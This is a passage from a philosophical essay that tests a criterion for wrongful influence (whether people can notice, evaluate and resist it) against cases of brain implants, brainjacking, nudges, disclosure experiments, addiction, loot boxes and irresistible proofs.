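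Yashar Saghai's account of nudges, by contrast, requires that people can resist them easily. Alex's case is a problem for the criterion if any single failure makes an influence objectionable, unless his agreement to the device covers urges like these. It is much less of a problem if evaluation matters most. Alex cared about avoiding seizures before he had the implant, and he can still ask whether the urges serve that aim. But the example is easiest to accept when his aims don't conflict. If he decides, knowing the risk, that finishing an essay tonight is worth a possible seizure, the device will override that decision for the sake of a goal he has held for longer.

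Lost Passion is the case that most clearly needs an evaluation condition. Victor is a skilled pianist with bipolar disorder, and playing has long helped him to cope with it. He agrees to an implant that steadies his emotions. It works, but it also dampens his passion for music. Kiener and Douglas describe two ways the story might continue:

- The implant begins to make his hands less dexterous. Other treatments would spare his playing, but he no longer cares about playing, so he continues to consent to the implant.
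- The implant has no such side effect, but he gives up a separate drug that controls a tremor in his hand. He won't be able to play well without it, and that no longer bothers him.

Victor may pass every standard test of mental capacity. He knows what will happen and nobody is pressuring him. Yet the implant seems to have produced the indifference that makes both decisions look reasonable to him. In the first version, the implant is helping to sustain the consent that keeps it running. Kiener and Douglas introduce the term "consent kinetics" for the forces that act on a person's consent in this way and for the moral significance of those forces.

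They think it would be reckless for Victor's doctors simply to accept either decision. In the second version, they suggest holding several discussions over time, or weakening or pausing the implant while he decides. Before fitting the implant, doctors could also ask a patient how they should treat his later decisions. They accept that the medical team may not, in the end, be able to treat Victor against his will.

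People often lose their passions, and doctors don't normally question a competent adult who has lost interest in the piano. Victor's old fervor may also have owed something to his illness, in which case his calmer view of music may be no less his own. These are reasons not to assume that the earlier Victor was right, but they don't show that his present consent is good evidence on its own. Pausing the implant is a fairly easy way to get better evidence.

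An implant can also impair someone's judgment without changing what he values. In another of Kiener and Douglas's cases, Robert is considering a stressful job far from his family and therapist. Whenever he starts to worry about it, his implant suppresses the worry. He takes the job and his mental health suffers. Robert still cares about his health and his family, but he has lost the feelings that would have made him notice they were at risk. For another patient, Taylor, a similar dulling of emotion after a trauma makes therapy possible. The same impairment of judgment can therefore be worth accepting for a while if the patient chose it for that purpose.

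### Hijacked implants

The patients discussed so far at least agreed to a device and knew who controlled it. Pugh and colleagues consider what happens when someone else takes control of the device, which they call brainjacking. In 2018 they knew of no such attack on a deep brain stimulator. But these devices accept commands by radio, and there were documented attacks on other medical implants, such as insulin pumps and pacemakers.

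A crude attacker might switch the stimulator off. A Parkinson's patient would probably notice at once because his symptoms would return, though he might not be able to do anything about it. An attacker who knew more about the patient and the position of his electrodes could try to alter his emotions or weaken his impulse control. If the electrodes were in the brain's reward circuits, the attacker might train him by rewarding some kinds of behavior with bursts of stimulation. The patient would then have no warning and no reason to suspect his own motives. This is objectionable on every reading of the criterion, and the advance-agreement exemption doesn't apply, because he agreed only to treatment by his doctors.

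An attacker could use the same electrode and settings as the patient's doctor. As in Bublitz's example of a stimulator that somebody else controls, the stimulation would be wrong because the patient did not know about it or consent to it, not because of how it physically reached the brain.

Pugh and colleagues' last case shows a further harm. Carl's stimulator controls his Parkinson's symptoms but makes him hypersexual, so he uses it only at home. Somebody turns it on while he is running errands, and he sexually harasses someone. The police and his doctors soon establish that the device was hacked. But Carl feels no different once the stimulation stops, and he begins to wonder whether he is himself now and whether he can ever be sure that an action is his own.

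Pugh and colleagues connect this to an old idea about freedom, on which a slave is unfree even if his master never gives him an order, because the master could. By that standard, an insecure implant reduces a patient's freedom even if nobody ever attacks it. The criterion doesn't cover that loss of freedom, because it applies to influences and here there may be none. It does cover part of what has happened to Carl. He knows that hijacking is possible, which is a kind of type disclosure, but he can't tell which of his impulses came from someone else, so he has reason to distrust all of them.

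## What it means to be able to resist an influence

Carl may seem to have been unable to resist his hijacked stimulator because he didn't know it was on. If he had known, he could at least have gone home. Many writers on nudges similarly assume that people can easily resist only what they can easily notice. If they are right, the criterion has fewer independent parts than it seems to, because anyone who fails the noticing condition also fails the resistance condition.

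### Saghai's three conditions

Thaler and Sunstein think a nudge must be easy and cheap to avoid, but they admit that they have no clear definition of "easily avoided". Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, offers one. An influence is resistible if a person can oppose the pressure to do something when she doesn't want to do it, and easily resistible if she can oppose it effortlessly. Three conditions have to hold for easy resistibility:

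1. She has the capacity to become aware of the pressure.
2. She has the capacity to inhibit the tendency that the pressure triggers.
3. Neither the influence nor her circumstances significantly undermine her relatively effortless use of these capacities.

Saghai argues that the first condition can be met even though nudges work through quick mental shortcuts that leave little time for thought. In his view, people monitor their own responses without paying attention to them, and this monitoring alerts them when a response clashes with something they want. The second condition covers both willpower and the ability to hold back from believing the first answer that comes to mind.

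The third condition excludes the most cases in practice. Time pressure, stress, fatigue, anxiety, distraction and deference to authority all make it harder to notice a pressure or resist it. Saghai gives the example of a television drug advertisement in which a monotonous voice lists the side effects over pictures of butterflies and happy people. A viewer can resist it, but not easily. Saghai calls influences like this "behavioural prods" rather than nudges. For a policy aimed at many people, he applies the test to an average member of the group, so misleading statistics might be easily resistible for mathematicians but not for most other people.

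The definition depends on what someone could do if she didn't want to go along, but a person with no prior view on the matter may have no such wish. Saghai originally denied that influences on such people could count as nudges. After criticism from Brynn Welch, Saghai accepted that these influences may or may not be easily resistible, which leaves open how to tell whether they are.

### Lies and omissions

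Suppose a car dealer tells a buyer that a car has never been in an accident, although he knows it has. Her attention and willpower are unimpaired. She knows he wants to make a sale, and she could walk out at any moment. Yet the lie may well deceive her. If he doesn't mention the accident at all, she doesn't even have a false statement to be suspicious of.

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin used deception to question the idea of easy resistibility. Saghai's reply to critics, *The concept of nudge and its moral significance* (2013), reports Dworkin's objection that people who speak of an "ability to easily resist" overlook the difference between having a capacity and exercising it. Deception doesn't weaken a buyer's capacities, but it may stop her from using them.

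Saghai largely agrees, and relies on the third condition to rule out such cases. Whether a particular deception undermines someone's use of her capacities is then an empirical question. In one of Saghai's examples, a campaign accurately tells students in Montana that 81 percent of them have four or fewer drinks a week. If the campaign inflated the figure, students would find it harder to resist, because they expect the authority addressing them to be truthful. In another case, researchers gave people the false memory that they had loved asparagus the first time they tried it. The participants then reported liking asparagus more and being willing to pay more for it. Bovens thought the participants could easily recognise the pressure. Saghai disagrees, because the researchers had presented the questionnaires as a study of food preferences and personality.

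The third condition doesn't fully solve the problem, though. The buyer could easily leave without the car if she didn't want it, so by the basic definition she can easily resist. The lie works by making her want it. She lacks a fair chance to judge whether she should, which is a failure of evaluation. The criterion has a separate condition for evaluation, so it can rule out the lie without implying that she was unable to resist.

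### From resistibility to transparency

Saghai's first condition fits a popular argument that nudges have to be transparent. De Marco and Douglas set it out in steps:

1. A nudge is permissible only if it is easy to resist.
2. A nudge is easy to resist only if the person can easily become aware of it.
3. A person can easily become aware of a nudge only if it is transparent.
4. So a nudge is permissible only if it is transparent.

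The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Most people who accept the first premise accept only a weaker version, that being hard to resist counts significantly against a nudge but isn't decisive. They usually appeal to autonomy, since such a nudge may take away a person's control over what she does. The argument relies on an idea like Saghai's first condition, but Saghai doesn't accept the first premise and thinks public health authorities may use more controlling influences when the choice matters little to the overall shape of someone's life.

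The third premise is true more or less by definition if a transparent nudge is one that the person could easily become aware of. De Marco and Douglas focus on the second premise, which most of its supporters accept in its strong form.

### Jacob and Liliana

Giovanni runs a company and wants his staff to buy the expensive, unhealthy snacks in its cafeteria. He has the snacks put at eye level and doesn't tell them why. One employee, Jacob, has avoided unhealthy food for years because he wants an athletic body. When he sees the snacks, he looks for something healthier and takes that. He has no idea that the arrangement might affect anyone's choice, and he may have no easy way of finding out. De Marco and Douglas think he has easily resisted the nudge.

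De Marco and Douglas use a second case to answer the objection that Jacob didn't resist anything, perhaps because the snacks didn't tempt him or because resisting takes effort and he made none. Liliana is on a diet, and the chocolate pudding tempts her, partly because of where it is. She reminds herself why she is dieting and that one exception tends to lead to another, and she leaves the pudding behind. She knows she is tempted but doesn't know that someone arranged for her to be. If Jacob didn't resist because he made no effort, and Liliana's resistance wasn't easy because she made some, it is hard to see what would count as easy resistance.

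A second objection is that Liliana resisted only an effect of the nudge, her stronger desire for pudding. To resist the nudge itself, she would have to reverse that effect as well as refuse the pudding. De Marco and Douglas find this objection implausible, but they also change the story to answer it. In the new version, Liliana imagines that the pudding is mud, and her desire for it fades. She has reversed the effect, still without knowing what caused it.

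The most serious objection is that resisting a nudge means *intending* to oppose it. De Marco and Douglas illustrate this with Lois Lane, who meets Superman but intends only to meet Clark Kent. Similarly, Liliana acts against the nudge but intends only to stick to her diet. Nobody can intend to oppose a nudge without being aware of it, so the second premise is true on this understanding of resistance.

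They reply that this would make the first premise implausible. Suppose Giovanni had secretly put the *healthy* food at eye level, for his employees' benefit. The nudge barely affects one diner, who thinks about lunch as she normally would and takes the unhealthy food she would have chosen anyway. Since she couldn't easily have learned about the nudge, she couldn't easily have intended to oppose it. The first premise would then make the nudge wrong, or at least count strongly against it, even though it would have been fine for Giovanni to place the food at random. They conclude that if resistibility matters morally, it must be the kind that doesn't require intending to oppose anyone.

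That seems right about lunch, but some people object to an influence because of who is behind it. An employee might want to refuse whatever Giovanni is pushing, good or bad, because she thinks her diet is none of his business. She can't act on that principle unless she knows he is pushing something. So intentional resistance protects something closer to her freedom to refuse Giovanni than to her control over what she eats.

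De Marco separates resisting an influence from defeating an attempt to influence in a blog post about a confused cafeteria manager. The manager wants to sell pudding, so he puts the salad at eye level, believing that people avoid food placed there, when in fact they are more likely to take it. A diner who takes the pudding has resisted the influence of the placement but has done what the manager wanted. A diner who takes the salad has defeated the manager's attempt but gone along with the influence. The criterion is whether someone can keep an influence from determining what she does, so it applies to the influence rather than the attempt.

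### What the cases leave of the awareness condition

Jacob and Liliana are good counterexamples to the claim that people can easily resist only what they can easily notice, but they may not refute Saghai's considered view. In the reply to critics, Saghai redescribes the first capacity as recognizing a conflict between one's goal and one's response, and accepts that this can happen without consciousness. People often control themselves through habit, and even rats can hold out for a later reward. Liliana recognizes that the pudding conflicts with her diet, and Jacob has a reliable habit. Neither recognizes that someone is influencing them. On this version, a person needs some sensitivity to threats to her goals, but she doesn't need to know where those threats come from.

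People can resist in this way only if they have a goal that the influence conflicts with. Suppose a colleague, Tess, has no particular views about snacks and takes the pudding because it is in front of her. She has no temptation she wants to overcome, so Liliana's technique is no use to her. If someone told her about the placement, she might ask herself whether she wanted pudding at all. De Marco and Douglas suspect that many people who are nudged resemble Jacob and Liliana. Whether they are right depends on how many people have already decided what to eat when they reach the counter.

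De Marco and Douglas aren't convinced even of the weaker premise that awareness *tends* to make nudges easier to resist. They imagine an employer who enrolls staff in a pension scheme by default and tells them that the default is meant to increase saving and does so. This transparency could make some employees less likely to opt out. They may think harder about the scheme and find that it suits them, or they may take the default as advice from someone who knows more about pensions.

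An employee who has thought about the scheme and likes it is less likely to opt out, but she could still leave as easily as before if she wanted to, and that is what counts under Saghai's definition. So the pension example shows that transparency can make a nudge more effective, but not that it makes the nudge harder to resist. De Marco and Douglas themselves say that the example gives at most a weak reason for doubt, and that the question needs answering separately for each nudge.

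### Whether telling people helps them resist

Experiments on disclosure test whether awareness brings resistance, though they may not settle the question. Researchers present the same nudge to two groups, tell only one group about it, and compare their choices. If awareness made people resist, the nudge should work less well on the group that was told.

Telling people about a nudge usually doesn't make it less effective. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, reviewed experiments on disclosure and found almost unanimous support for this view. Most of the experiments used defaults, for example in donations to charity. Only one study of defaults with real stakes found a weaker effect after disclosure. In that study, the share of people giving part of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62 to 50 percent. Disclosure also weakened a nudge toward the riskier choice in a lottery experiment.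 In some other studies, at least one version of the disclosure made people more likely to go along with the default.

*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 effects from 23 publications. On average, disclosed nudges changed behavior slightly more than covert ones, by 0.12 standard deviations. If half of the participants kept a covert default, for example, about 55 percent would keep a disclosed one. But two corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results, reduced this difference to about zero, while a third raised it to 0.40. The difference also disappeared when the researchers used only studies that included a group with no nudge. About 88 percent of the effects came from defaults, so the safest conclusion is that disclosure doesn't usually weaken the kinds of nudge that researchers have tested.

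It doesn't follow that people who know about a nudge can't resist it. A disclosed nudge might keep its effect for at least three reasons:

- People don't take in the disclosure.
- They take it in but are happy to go along with the nudge.
- They take it in and would rather not go along, but the nudge works on them anyway.

Only the third would be a case of awareness without resistance, and the experiments rarely separate it from the others.

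There is good evidence that people often remain unaware of an influence even when it is disclosed. Michaelsen points out that in several studies, about half of participants or fewer correctly answered simple questions about what the disclosure said. In a pair of studies, about a third of people noticed a preselected option without any disclosure, and just under 60 percent noticed it when a message disclosed it. Many people in the "transparent" group were therefore unaware of the preselected option, while many in the "covert" group had noticed it.

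The second probably happens a lot too, because the choices tend to matter little to people and the nudges tend to steer them toward something they approve of. Often the researchers also benefit directly, since the most common task is answering extra survey questions without pay. Participants read in one disclosure that by going along with the nudge they would guarantee that the research met its objectives. People recruited online, who depend on researchers to approve their work, may take such a message as an instruction. The stakes were higher in an experiment by Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues on climate donations, in which, according to Michaelsen, the nudge encouraged people to give away 8 of the 10 euros they had received for taking part. The default still worked when it was transparent.

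Gerver, Banerjee and John (2024), in *Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare*, come closer to testing people who would rather not be nudged. They explained default nudges to 1,518 people in the United Kingdom and asked whether they consented to being nudged. Then, whatever the answer, they gave everyone the same default, which was to donate £2 of any extra winnings to a charity of their choice. Of the 437 who had refused, 66 percent kept the default, compared with 68 percent of those who had consented. The researchers then told participants about the nudge and let them change their donation, but only 7 percent of the refusers wanted to.

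The refusers reported about 1.3 points more resentment than the others on a scale from 0 to 10. This may have been because the researchers ignored their wishes, or because people who refuse to be nudged dislike nudges more anyway. Their choices are also hard to interpret, because many may have been glad to give £2 even though they objected to the method, and no group chose without a default for comparison. The study therefore shows that people can dislike being nudged and still stand by the result, but it does not show that they were unable to resist.

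Averages may also hide people who respond in opposite ways. Schütze, Spitzer and Wichardt (2025), in *Nudging*, found that disclosure didn't weaken a default on average, but that its effect varied with how long people took to decide. According to the working-paper version, disclosure made only slow deciders more likely to keep the default, though those among them who tend to push back against threats to their freedom left it more often. Knowing about a nudge may matter mainly to people who stop to think about it. The finding stated in the title of *Thinking about default enrollment lowers vaccination intentions and public support* (2024), a study in the G7 countries, is consistent with this.

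A nudge that still works after people are told about it needn't be powerful, either. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (Dung, 2025) cites a comparison in which nudges changed behavior by an average of 8.7 percentage points in published academic trials, but by only 1.4 points in 126 trials by two large American "nudge units", where the researchers could see every result. At the lower figure, a nudge changes what one or two people in a hundred do. We can infer little from this about how easily those people could have resisted, since they may have been unable to or may not have cared enough to try.

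In a better experiment, researchers would first find out what people want, then nudge some of them toward something else and check that they understood the disclosure. If those who still wanted the original option chose it less often than similar people who weren't nudged, awareness would have failed to protect them. Until someone does this on a large scale, the clearest examples of awareness without resistance come from outside the research on nudges, such as the barista's customer who learns about the antidepressant after emptying his cup. Awareness does sometimes seem to help, as it may have for viewers who had been warned about subliminal advertisements. But it doesn't guarantee that someone can resist an influence, and it isn't necessary either, since Liliana can resist one she can't notice.

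### Resisting once, removing the influence and undoing its result

An influence can be easy to resist every time it occurs and still change what someone does over a year. When Liliana leaves the pudding behind, she resists the nudge once, but the pudding will be at eye level again tomorrow. Suppose she resists 98 percent of the time, and that each day is independent of the others. Over 250 working days, she should expect to give in about five times, and her chance of never giving in is less than 1 percent.

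To remove the influence, she would have to get Giovanni to rearrange the counter, or eat somewhere else. This usually takes more awareness than resisting once, because she needs some idea of what is tempting her. Knowing that Giovanni arranged the counter would help her even more, since she could then complain to the right person. The noticing condition can therefore protect her ability to remove an influence, which the ability to resist a single temptation does not, and this is a reason to keep the two conditions separate.

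Undoing the result of an influence is different from resisting it once or removing it. It may only require putting the pudding back before paying, but other results are harder to reverse. Someone with the false memory about asparagus could resist once by refusing a plate of it tonight. If the researchers told her that the memory was false, she might stop believing it, which would remove the influence. But she might still like asparagus, in which case the result would not have been undone.

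As defined, the criterion requires only that a person be able to resist an influence while it is operating. That is enough when the influence affects a single choice, such as what to have for lunch. But when an influence recurs every day or leaves a lasting change, a person may be able to resist it in this sense and still have good reason to object that she can't make it stop or undo the change.

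## Influence that is known but cannot be resisted

Addiction is the usual example of an influence that people know about and still can't resist. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes two people with the same physical addiction to a drug. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the second desire. He tries to resist the craving and fails. The willing addict is glad of his craving and would try to renew it if it began to fade.

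Frankfurt thinks that neither the unwilling addict's will nor the willing addict's is free, because each would take the drug whether or not he wanted to be moved by his desire for it. But the willing addict may still take it freely and be responsible for doing so, since he wants to be moved by that desire.

An addiction is an intervention only if someone else caused it. So suppose that a dealer, Kurt, secretly laced two men's cigarettes until they were addicted and then told them. One is now a willing addict and the other an unwilling one. Both know what Kurt did and can judge the craving by their own standards, but neither can resist it. The criterion treats them alike, although the unwilling addict has the more obvious complaint. That seems defensible because the willing addict's approval came after the drug had started working on him, so it may be no better as evidence than the contentment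 of a patient whose stimulator makes her content.

The criterion is whether someone can resist an influence, not whether the influence reduces his control. The difference matters in one of Douglas's variants of the Lucien case, where a brain tumour fixes Lucien's gloom at a level he can't change. Secretly stimulating his brain to lift the gloom therefore doesn't reduce his control, but Douglas still thinks it wrongs him. Similarly, secretly medicating the unwilling addict to weaken his craving would give him more control over his life, and he could still object.

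### Whether a craving is ever irresistible

In *Disordered Appetites* (1999), the philosopher Gary Watson doubts that desires are literally irresistible. Someone pushed off a wall falls however hard he tries not to, whereas someone who gives in to a craving finds, prepares and takes the drug on purpose. Watson argues that the craving holds his attention and colors his judgment rather than overpowering him as a stronger opponent would, so there may be no moment at which he tried as hard as he could and failed. Watson still thinks that addiction can seriously impair self-control.

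Experiments with incentives support part of this. In *Incentives Improve Outcome in Outpatient Behavioral Treatment of Cocaine Dependence*, Stephen Higgins and colleagues (1994) randomly assigned 40 people to counselling alone or to counselling plus vouchers for goods, which they earned by giving cocaine-free urine samples. In the voucher group, 75 percent completed the 24 weeks of treatment, compared with 40 percent in the other group. The voucher group's longest periods of unbroken abstinence averaged 11.7 weeks, compared with 6.0 weeks for those who had counselling alone.

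Nancy Petry and colleagues (2005) ran a larger trial with 415 users of cocaine and other stimulants, some of whom could win prizes for clean samples. In the prize group, 18.7 percent stayed abstinent for all 12 weeks, compared with 4.9 percent of those who received only the usual care.

Gift vouchers can influence whether people take cocaine but not whether they have a seizure, so the two aren't much alike. At least some of the people in the trials could resist their cravings on many occasions. But more than 80 percent of those offered prizes didn't abstain for 12 consecutive weeks, and the trials can't show whether they were unable to or just didn't.

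An incentive also changes the situation it is meant to test, because it gives the person an extra reason to refrain, with a reward that comes soon. Someone who can turn down cocaine for a voucher on Friday may be unable to turn it down for the sake of his health in ten years. The trials therefore show that many addicts have some capacity for self-control, but not that they can use it for the reasons they already have.

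"She can't resist" might therefore mean any of three things:

- She cannot resist, however hard she tries and whatever she stands to gain. Ana is in this position with the electrode, and so is the barista's customer once he has emptied his cup.
- She can resist only at great cost, such as weeks of withdrawal or constant vigilance.
- She predictably will not resist, although she could at little cost. A man who has "given up" smoking may accept a cigarette after every dinner party.

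The criterion has to count an influence as irresistible when resisting it would be very hard or dangerous, at least when somebody else made it so. A robber's victim could keep her wallet and risk being shot, but that doesn't make the threat acceptable. If the criterion covered only influences that are literally impossible to resist, Kurt could defend himself by citing the voucher trials.

Predictably giving in to an influence shouldn't by itself count as being unable to resist it. A committed vegetarian predictably refuses steak, and nobody infers that she is unable to eat it. But someone who would find it very hard to resist can look the same from outside as someone who is merely predictable, since both give in. Incentives offer a rough way to tell them apart. If ten dollars is enough to make someone refrain every time, refraining probably isn't very hard for her, though ten dollars means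 more to some people than to others.

### The open tempter

Klenk quotes a case from the philosopher Moti Gorin in which Adams and Wilson are competing for a promotion. Wilson is a recovering alcoholic. Adams drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and vividly describes the pleasures of being drunk, and he does not hide his intentions. After a particularly stressful event, she takes a drink, relapses, misses days at work and loses the promotion to him.

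Wilson knows what Adams is doing and why, and she judges that she should stay sober. Whether his tempting is objectionable under the criterion therefore depends on how hard it was to resist. She had presumably refused him many times, so each offer may have been resistible on an ordinary day. She fails the resistance condition if the stress made refusing very hard, but the influence is not objectionable under the criterion if she could have refused fairly easily and just didn't.

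Adams has behaved badly either way, partly because he set out to harm her. He would have wronged her in the same way by slashing her tires before the interview. But he also used her own craving against her judgment, which seems wrong even if she might have resisted it.

His openness does make some difference. If Wilson knows what he is doing, she can keep away from him, tell her friends or complain to a manager. If he had posed as a friendly colleague who liked a drink after work, she might have done none of these things, and he would have betrayed her trust as well. So disclosure lessens the wrong to the extent that it helps her escape his influence.

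But suppose they share an office and the manager won't listen. Knowing his plan then gives her little protection, and she has to watch a colleague try to exploit her weakness day after day. Klenk cites Allen Wood, a philosopher who finds it "more appalling than reassuring" that advertising can manipulate people without deceiving them. In Wilson's case, disclosure removes the deception and leaves something closer to bullying. A legal argument in *Enslaving Minds* allows for this change, because it holds that the right to freedom of thought plausibly covers coercion and other practices that undermine or bypass mental autonomy without being manipulative.

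Seeing through an influence can also fail to protect people for reasons unrelated to willpower. In a wartime example from Krstić and Saville, which Klenk also quotes, Japanese propagandists promised good treatment to African American soldiers who defected. Those soldiers knew the promise was a trick, but white soldiers couldn't be sure that they knew, or that other white soldiers trusted them. The resulting distrust led the army to withdraw the African American units. Even a soldier who dismissed the promise could have reason to worry about what others would do.

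### Loot boxes

Loot boxes in video games are a more ordinary case of open temptation. Deceptive Design's *Exploiting addiction* explains that they use a random number generator to sell players a chance of winning virtual items that bring status or an advantage in the game. Most boxes contain something dull, but occasionally one contains something the player badly wants. Because she never knows which one it will be, she has a reason to open another. Psychologists have long known that unpredictable rewards make behavior persistent, and slot machines work in the same way.

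Suppose Mina wants a rare sword. Each box costs $2 and has a 1 percent chance of containing it, and the game displays these odds. She can work out that the sword will cost $200 on average, and that she has about a 37 percent chance of not getting it in 100 boxes, because 0.99 to the power of 100 is about 0.37.

This information corrects some mistakes, such as the belief that after 99 dull boxes she is due a good one. But it covers the odds, not how random rewards affect her. A more useful notice would explain that the game gives rewards at random because this makes people keep buying. Even that might not remove an urge she has developed over several months.

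As with the barista's customer, the timing of the disclosure matters. Before Mina buys her first box, she can easily act on either notice, but once she has the habit, the same notice may leave her aware of her spending but unable to stop. Daniel, the patient in Kiener and Douglas who kept turning up his own implant, is in a similar position.

The criterion's result also depends on the player, even when the design is identical. A player who buys three boxes and gets bored can notice, evaluate and resist the influence, but one who has tried repeatedly to stop may not be able to resist it with reasonable effort.

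Douglas objects to loot boxes for a different reason. In the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New Book*, Douglas begins with a stranger who strokes the back of your neck on a packed train. You would have a complaint about the stranger even if you could easily have stepped aside. Douglas suggests that a designer who uses loot boxes to boost your desire to keep playing may commit a similar trespass on your mind. If the comparison holds, Mina can have a complaint about the game even if she could easily stop playing.

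### A proof that nobody can resist

The cases so far suggest that the criterion may be too lenient when people can resist an influence. It is also too strict, because some influences are impossible to resist but wrong nobody.

Priya believes that there is a largest prime number. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Her friend Sol asks her to imagine a complete list of the primes, multiply them all together and add 1. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so no prime on the list divides it. But every whole number greater than 1 is divisible by at least one prime, so the list, however long, must be missing a prime. Once Priya has understood each step, she can't go on believing that there is a largest prime.

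She can notice this influence and evaluate it, but she can't resist it. If failing one condition is enough to make an influence wrong, Sol has wronged her. If wrongness is a matter of degree, a clear proof is more objectionable than a muddled one, which is absurd. If all three conditions must fail, Sol hasn't wronged her, but then Ruth didn't wrong Ana by drugging her coffee either.

There are reasons to doubt that Priya could resist the proof even if she really wanted to. Stevens and Casey argue in *Asking before Arguing?* that reasons, once we understand them, change our beliefs in ways outside our direct voluntary control. *The Powers that Bind* likewise holds that people can't directly form beliefs for non-epistemic reasons, meaning considerations other than whether the belief is true, though it treats this as a contingent fact about human beings. If someone offered Priya a thousand dollars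 to keep her old belief, she might wish she could, but the money wouldn't help her do it, so by the test of incentives the proof is harder to resist than cocaine.

Stevens and Casey allow for indirect control. A person can avoid a discussion, look for counterarguments or reread authors who take the other side. But avoidance works only before she has understood the argument, and if the proof is valid, further study should confirm it.

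They also consider whether people should get consent before arguing, since arguments act on beliefs in this way, but they reject a general requirement. A speaker who asks "May I give you an argument that there is no largest prime?" has already told the listener something that could change her mind, so the speaker would need consent to ask for consent. Arguments also give "due notice", because someone who openly presents a reason invites the listener to check whether it is a good one. This resembles the noticing and evaluation conditions and suggests that meeting them can make up for a lack of resistibility.

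Stevens and Casey make an exception for what they call momentous arguments. An argument about God's existence may be a pastime for a comfortable agnostic but could upend the life of a believer struggling with unwanted doubts. They also mention someone who refuses to hear evidence of a partner's unfaithfulness because oppressive laws make it impossible to leave. An irresistible argument may therefore wrong someone if it forces her to believe something she had good reason to avoid believing. But irresistibility can't be enough to make an argument wrongful, because Sol's proof is just as irresistible and doesn't wrong Priya.

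### Sensitivity to reasons as a rival test

Unlike the effect of the drug in Ana's coffee, the proof's effect depends on the reasons for the change. If Sol had forgotten to add 1, the argument would have failed, and Priya could have noticed and kept her belief. The drug would have made Ana trust Tom even if he were a crook. This suggests that an influence is wrong when it changes a mind through a process that doesn't respond to the reasons for or against the change.

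*The Right to Mental Autonomy* defends a broad version of this view. Ratoff analyzes this right as a right to form attitudes in light of reasons, and concludes that a way of influencing someone's thinking is fully permissible only if it seeks to engage her rational faculties. This excludes drugs and subliminal messages, and also advertising and nudges that give no reasons.

In *Protecting Minds* (2026), Douglas defends a narrower right against mental interference. It protects people from some actions that alter their mental states through processes that don't respond to the reasons for or against the change. Douglas argues for this right partly from cases like Lucien's and partly from self-ownership. If people own themselves, they own their minds, and so have a right against interference with them. The right most obviously rules out brain interventions without consent, but Douglas thinks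 conditioning, including through loot boxes, can infringe it too.

Douglas's earlier article shows why the account needed to cover psychological influences. It started from a narrower sufficient condition, that someone interferes with a mind if he alters it by purely physical means, with no mental process in between. Douglas then considered a case called Buzzing Sound. While Lucien is asleep and having a gloomy dream, you play a noise like the buzzing a lamp made when he once received good news. He associates the noise with the news, and his dream becomes less gloomy. The association is a mental process, so the physical condition doesn't cover the case, yet Douglas found it plausible that you interfere with Lucien's mind. Insensitivity to reasons covers both the noise and the electrode, because the effect of each doesn't depend on whether Lucien has any reason to feel better.

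It is hard to say how sensitive a process has to be. One question in the earlier article is whether someone who wants to engage another person's reason must state a reason outright, or whether a pointed question or a frown would do. Another is whether the other person must explicitly recognize the reason or need only respond in a way that tracks it.

A loose standard permits too many interventions. Neil Levy has defended nudges against the charge that they fail to give reasons. Douglas argues in *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too* (2022) that if such defenses succeed, they also apply to some brain interventions that people never agreed to.

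A strict standard rules out too much. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, a report on Douglas's research project in the European Union's database of funded research, the most important objection to the right is that it implausibly implies that some mundane influences, including standard marketing techniques, are unacceptable. Douglas limits the right to significant changes, which helps to exclude influences such as a jingle or a whiff of perfume. But small changes can have large consequences, as when the perfume leads to a marriage, and Douglas is unsure whether such consequences count toward the size of an interference.

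### Where the two tests disagree

Under the rival account, Kurt interfered with his victims' minds whether or not they can resist the craving, because he gave it to them through a process that had nothing to do with whether they had reason to want the drug. An advantage of this account is that it doesn't require working out how hard it would be for them to resist. But the voucher trials show that how addicts respond to their cravings is partly sensitive to reasons, so the account has to distinguish how a desire arises from how someone acts on it.

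It also gives a plausible verdict on part of what Adams does. The sight and smell of alcohol stir Wilson's craving whatever her reasons for staying sober, so his drinking in front of her is open to objection even if she could have refused. The verdict on his descriptions is less clear. Being drunk may well have the pleasures he mentions, in which case he is giving her reasons, though very one-sided ones.

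Neither test explains why Adams is so much worse than a colleague who innocently orders wine at lunch. The colleague's glass may stir the same craving through the same process, and Wilson may find it just as hard to resist. Adams differs from the colleague because he wants Wilson to relapse. Insensitivity to reasons also cannot fully explain the propaganda case, because the soldiers' distrust was a fairly reasonable response to real uncertainty about one another.

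A hidden influence can be guided by good reasons, too. Suppose software controls the electrode in Ana's brain. It checks people's records accurately and removes her wariness only toward those who deserve her trust. Ana can't notice, evaluate or resist any of this, so it is wrongful on every reading of the criterion. Under the rival account, the verdict depends on what counts as the process. The process is highly sensitive to whether Tom is trustworthy if it includes the software, but insensitive if it includes only what happens in Ana's mind and brain, since the current would make her trust anyone the software selected.

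Counting only Ana's side seems better. A right that protects her mind from Ruth shouldn't lapse because Ruth is well informed.

Now suppose Ruth influences Ana's attention instead. Ana is skimming a page about her new colleagues, and Ruth has made one line brighter than the rest, but too slightly for Ana to notice. The line truthfully says that Tom once took the blame for a mistake that wasn't his. Ana reads it and trusts him because of what it says. If it had said that he let someone else take the blame, she would have trusted him less.

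If failing one condition is enough to make an influence wrongful, then the brightening is wrong under the criterion because it is hidden. Under the rival account, little is wrong with it, since Ana's trust responds to evidence she can read and assess. This verdict is more plausible, as long as Ruth isn't being selective. If Ruth brightens every line in Tom's favor and none against him, each of Ana's beliefs may respond to a reason while her overall opinion of him is slanted. Ana could correct for this only if she knew that someone was directing her attention, so being able to notice the influence would matter again.

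### Resisting when there is reason to

A defender of the criterion could try to repair it by requiring only that people be able to resist an influence when they have reason to. Sol's proof meets this requirement because Priya has no reason to reject a valid proof, and if it had contained a clear mistake, she could have found it and rejected the conclusion.

Kurt still wrongs both the unwilling addict and the willing one. The unwilling addict has plenty of reason to resist the drug but can't, or can only with great difficulty. The willing addict sees no reason to resist, but he would be just as addicted if he developed a heart condition that made the drug dangerous. The implant that gives Alex an urge to rest would also fail the test if he had good reason to finish his essay, unless his agreement to the device covered that situation.

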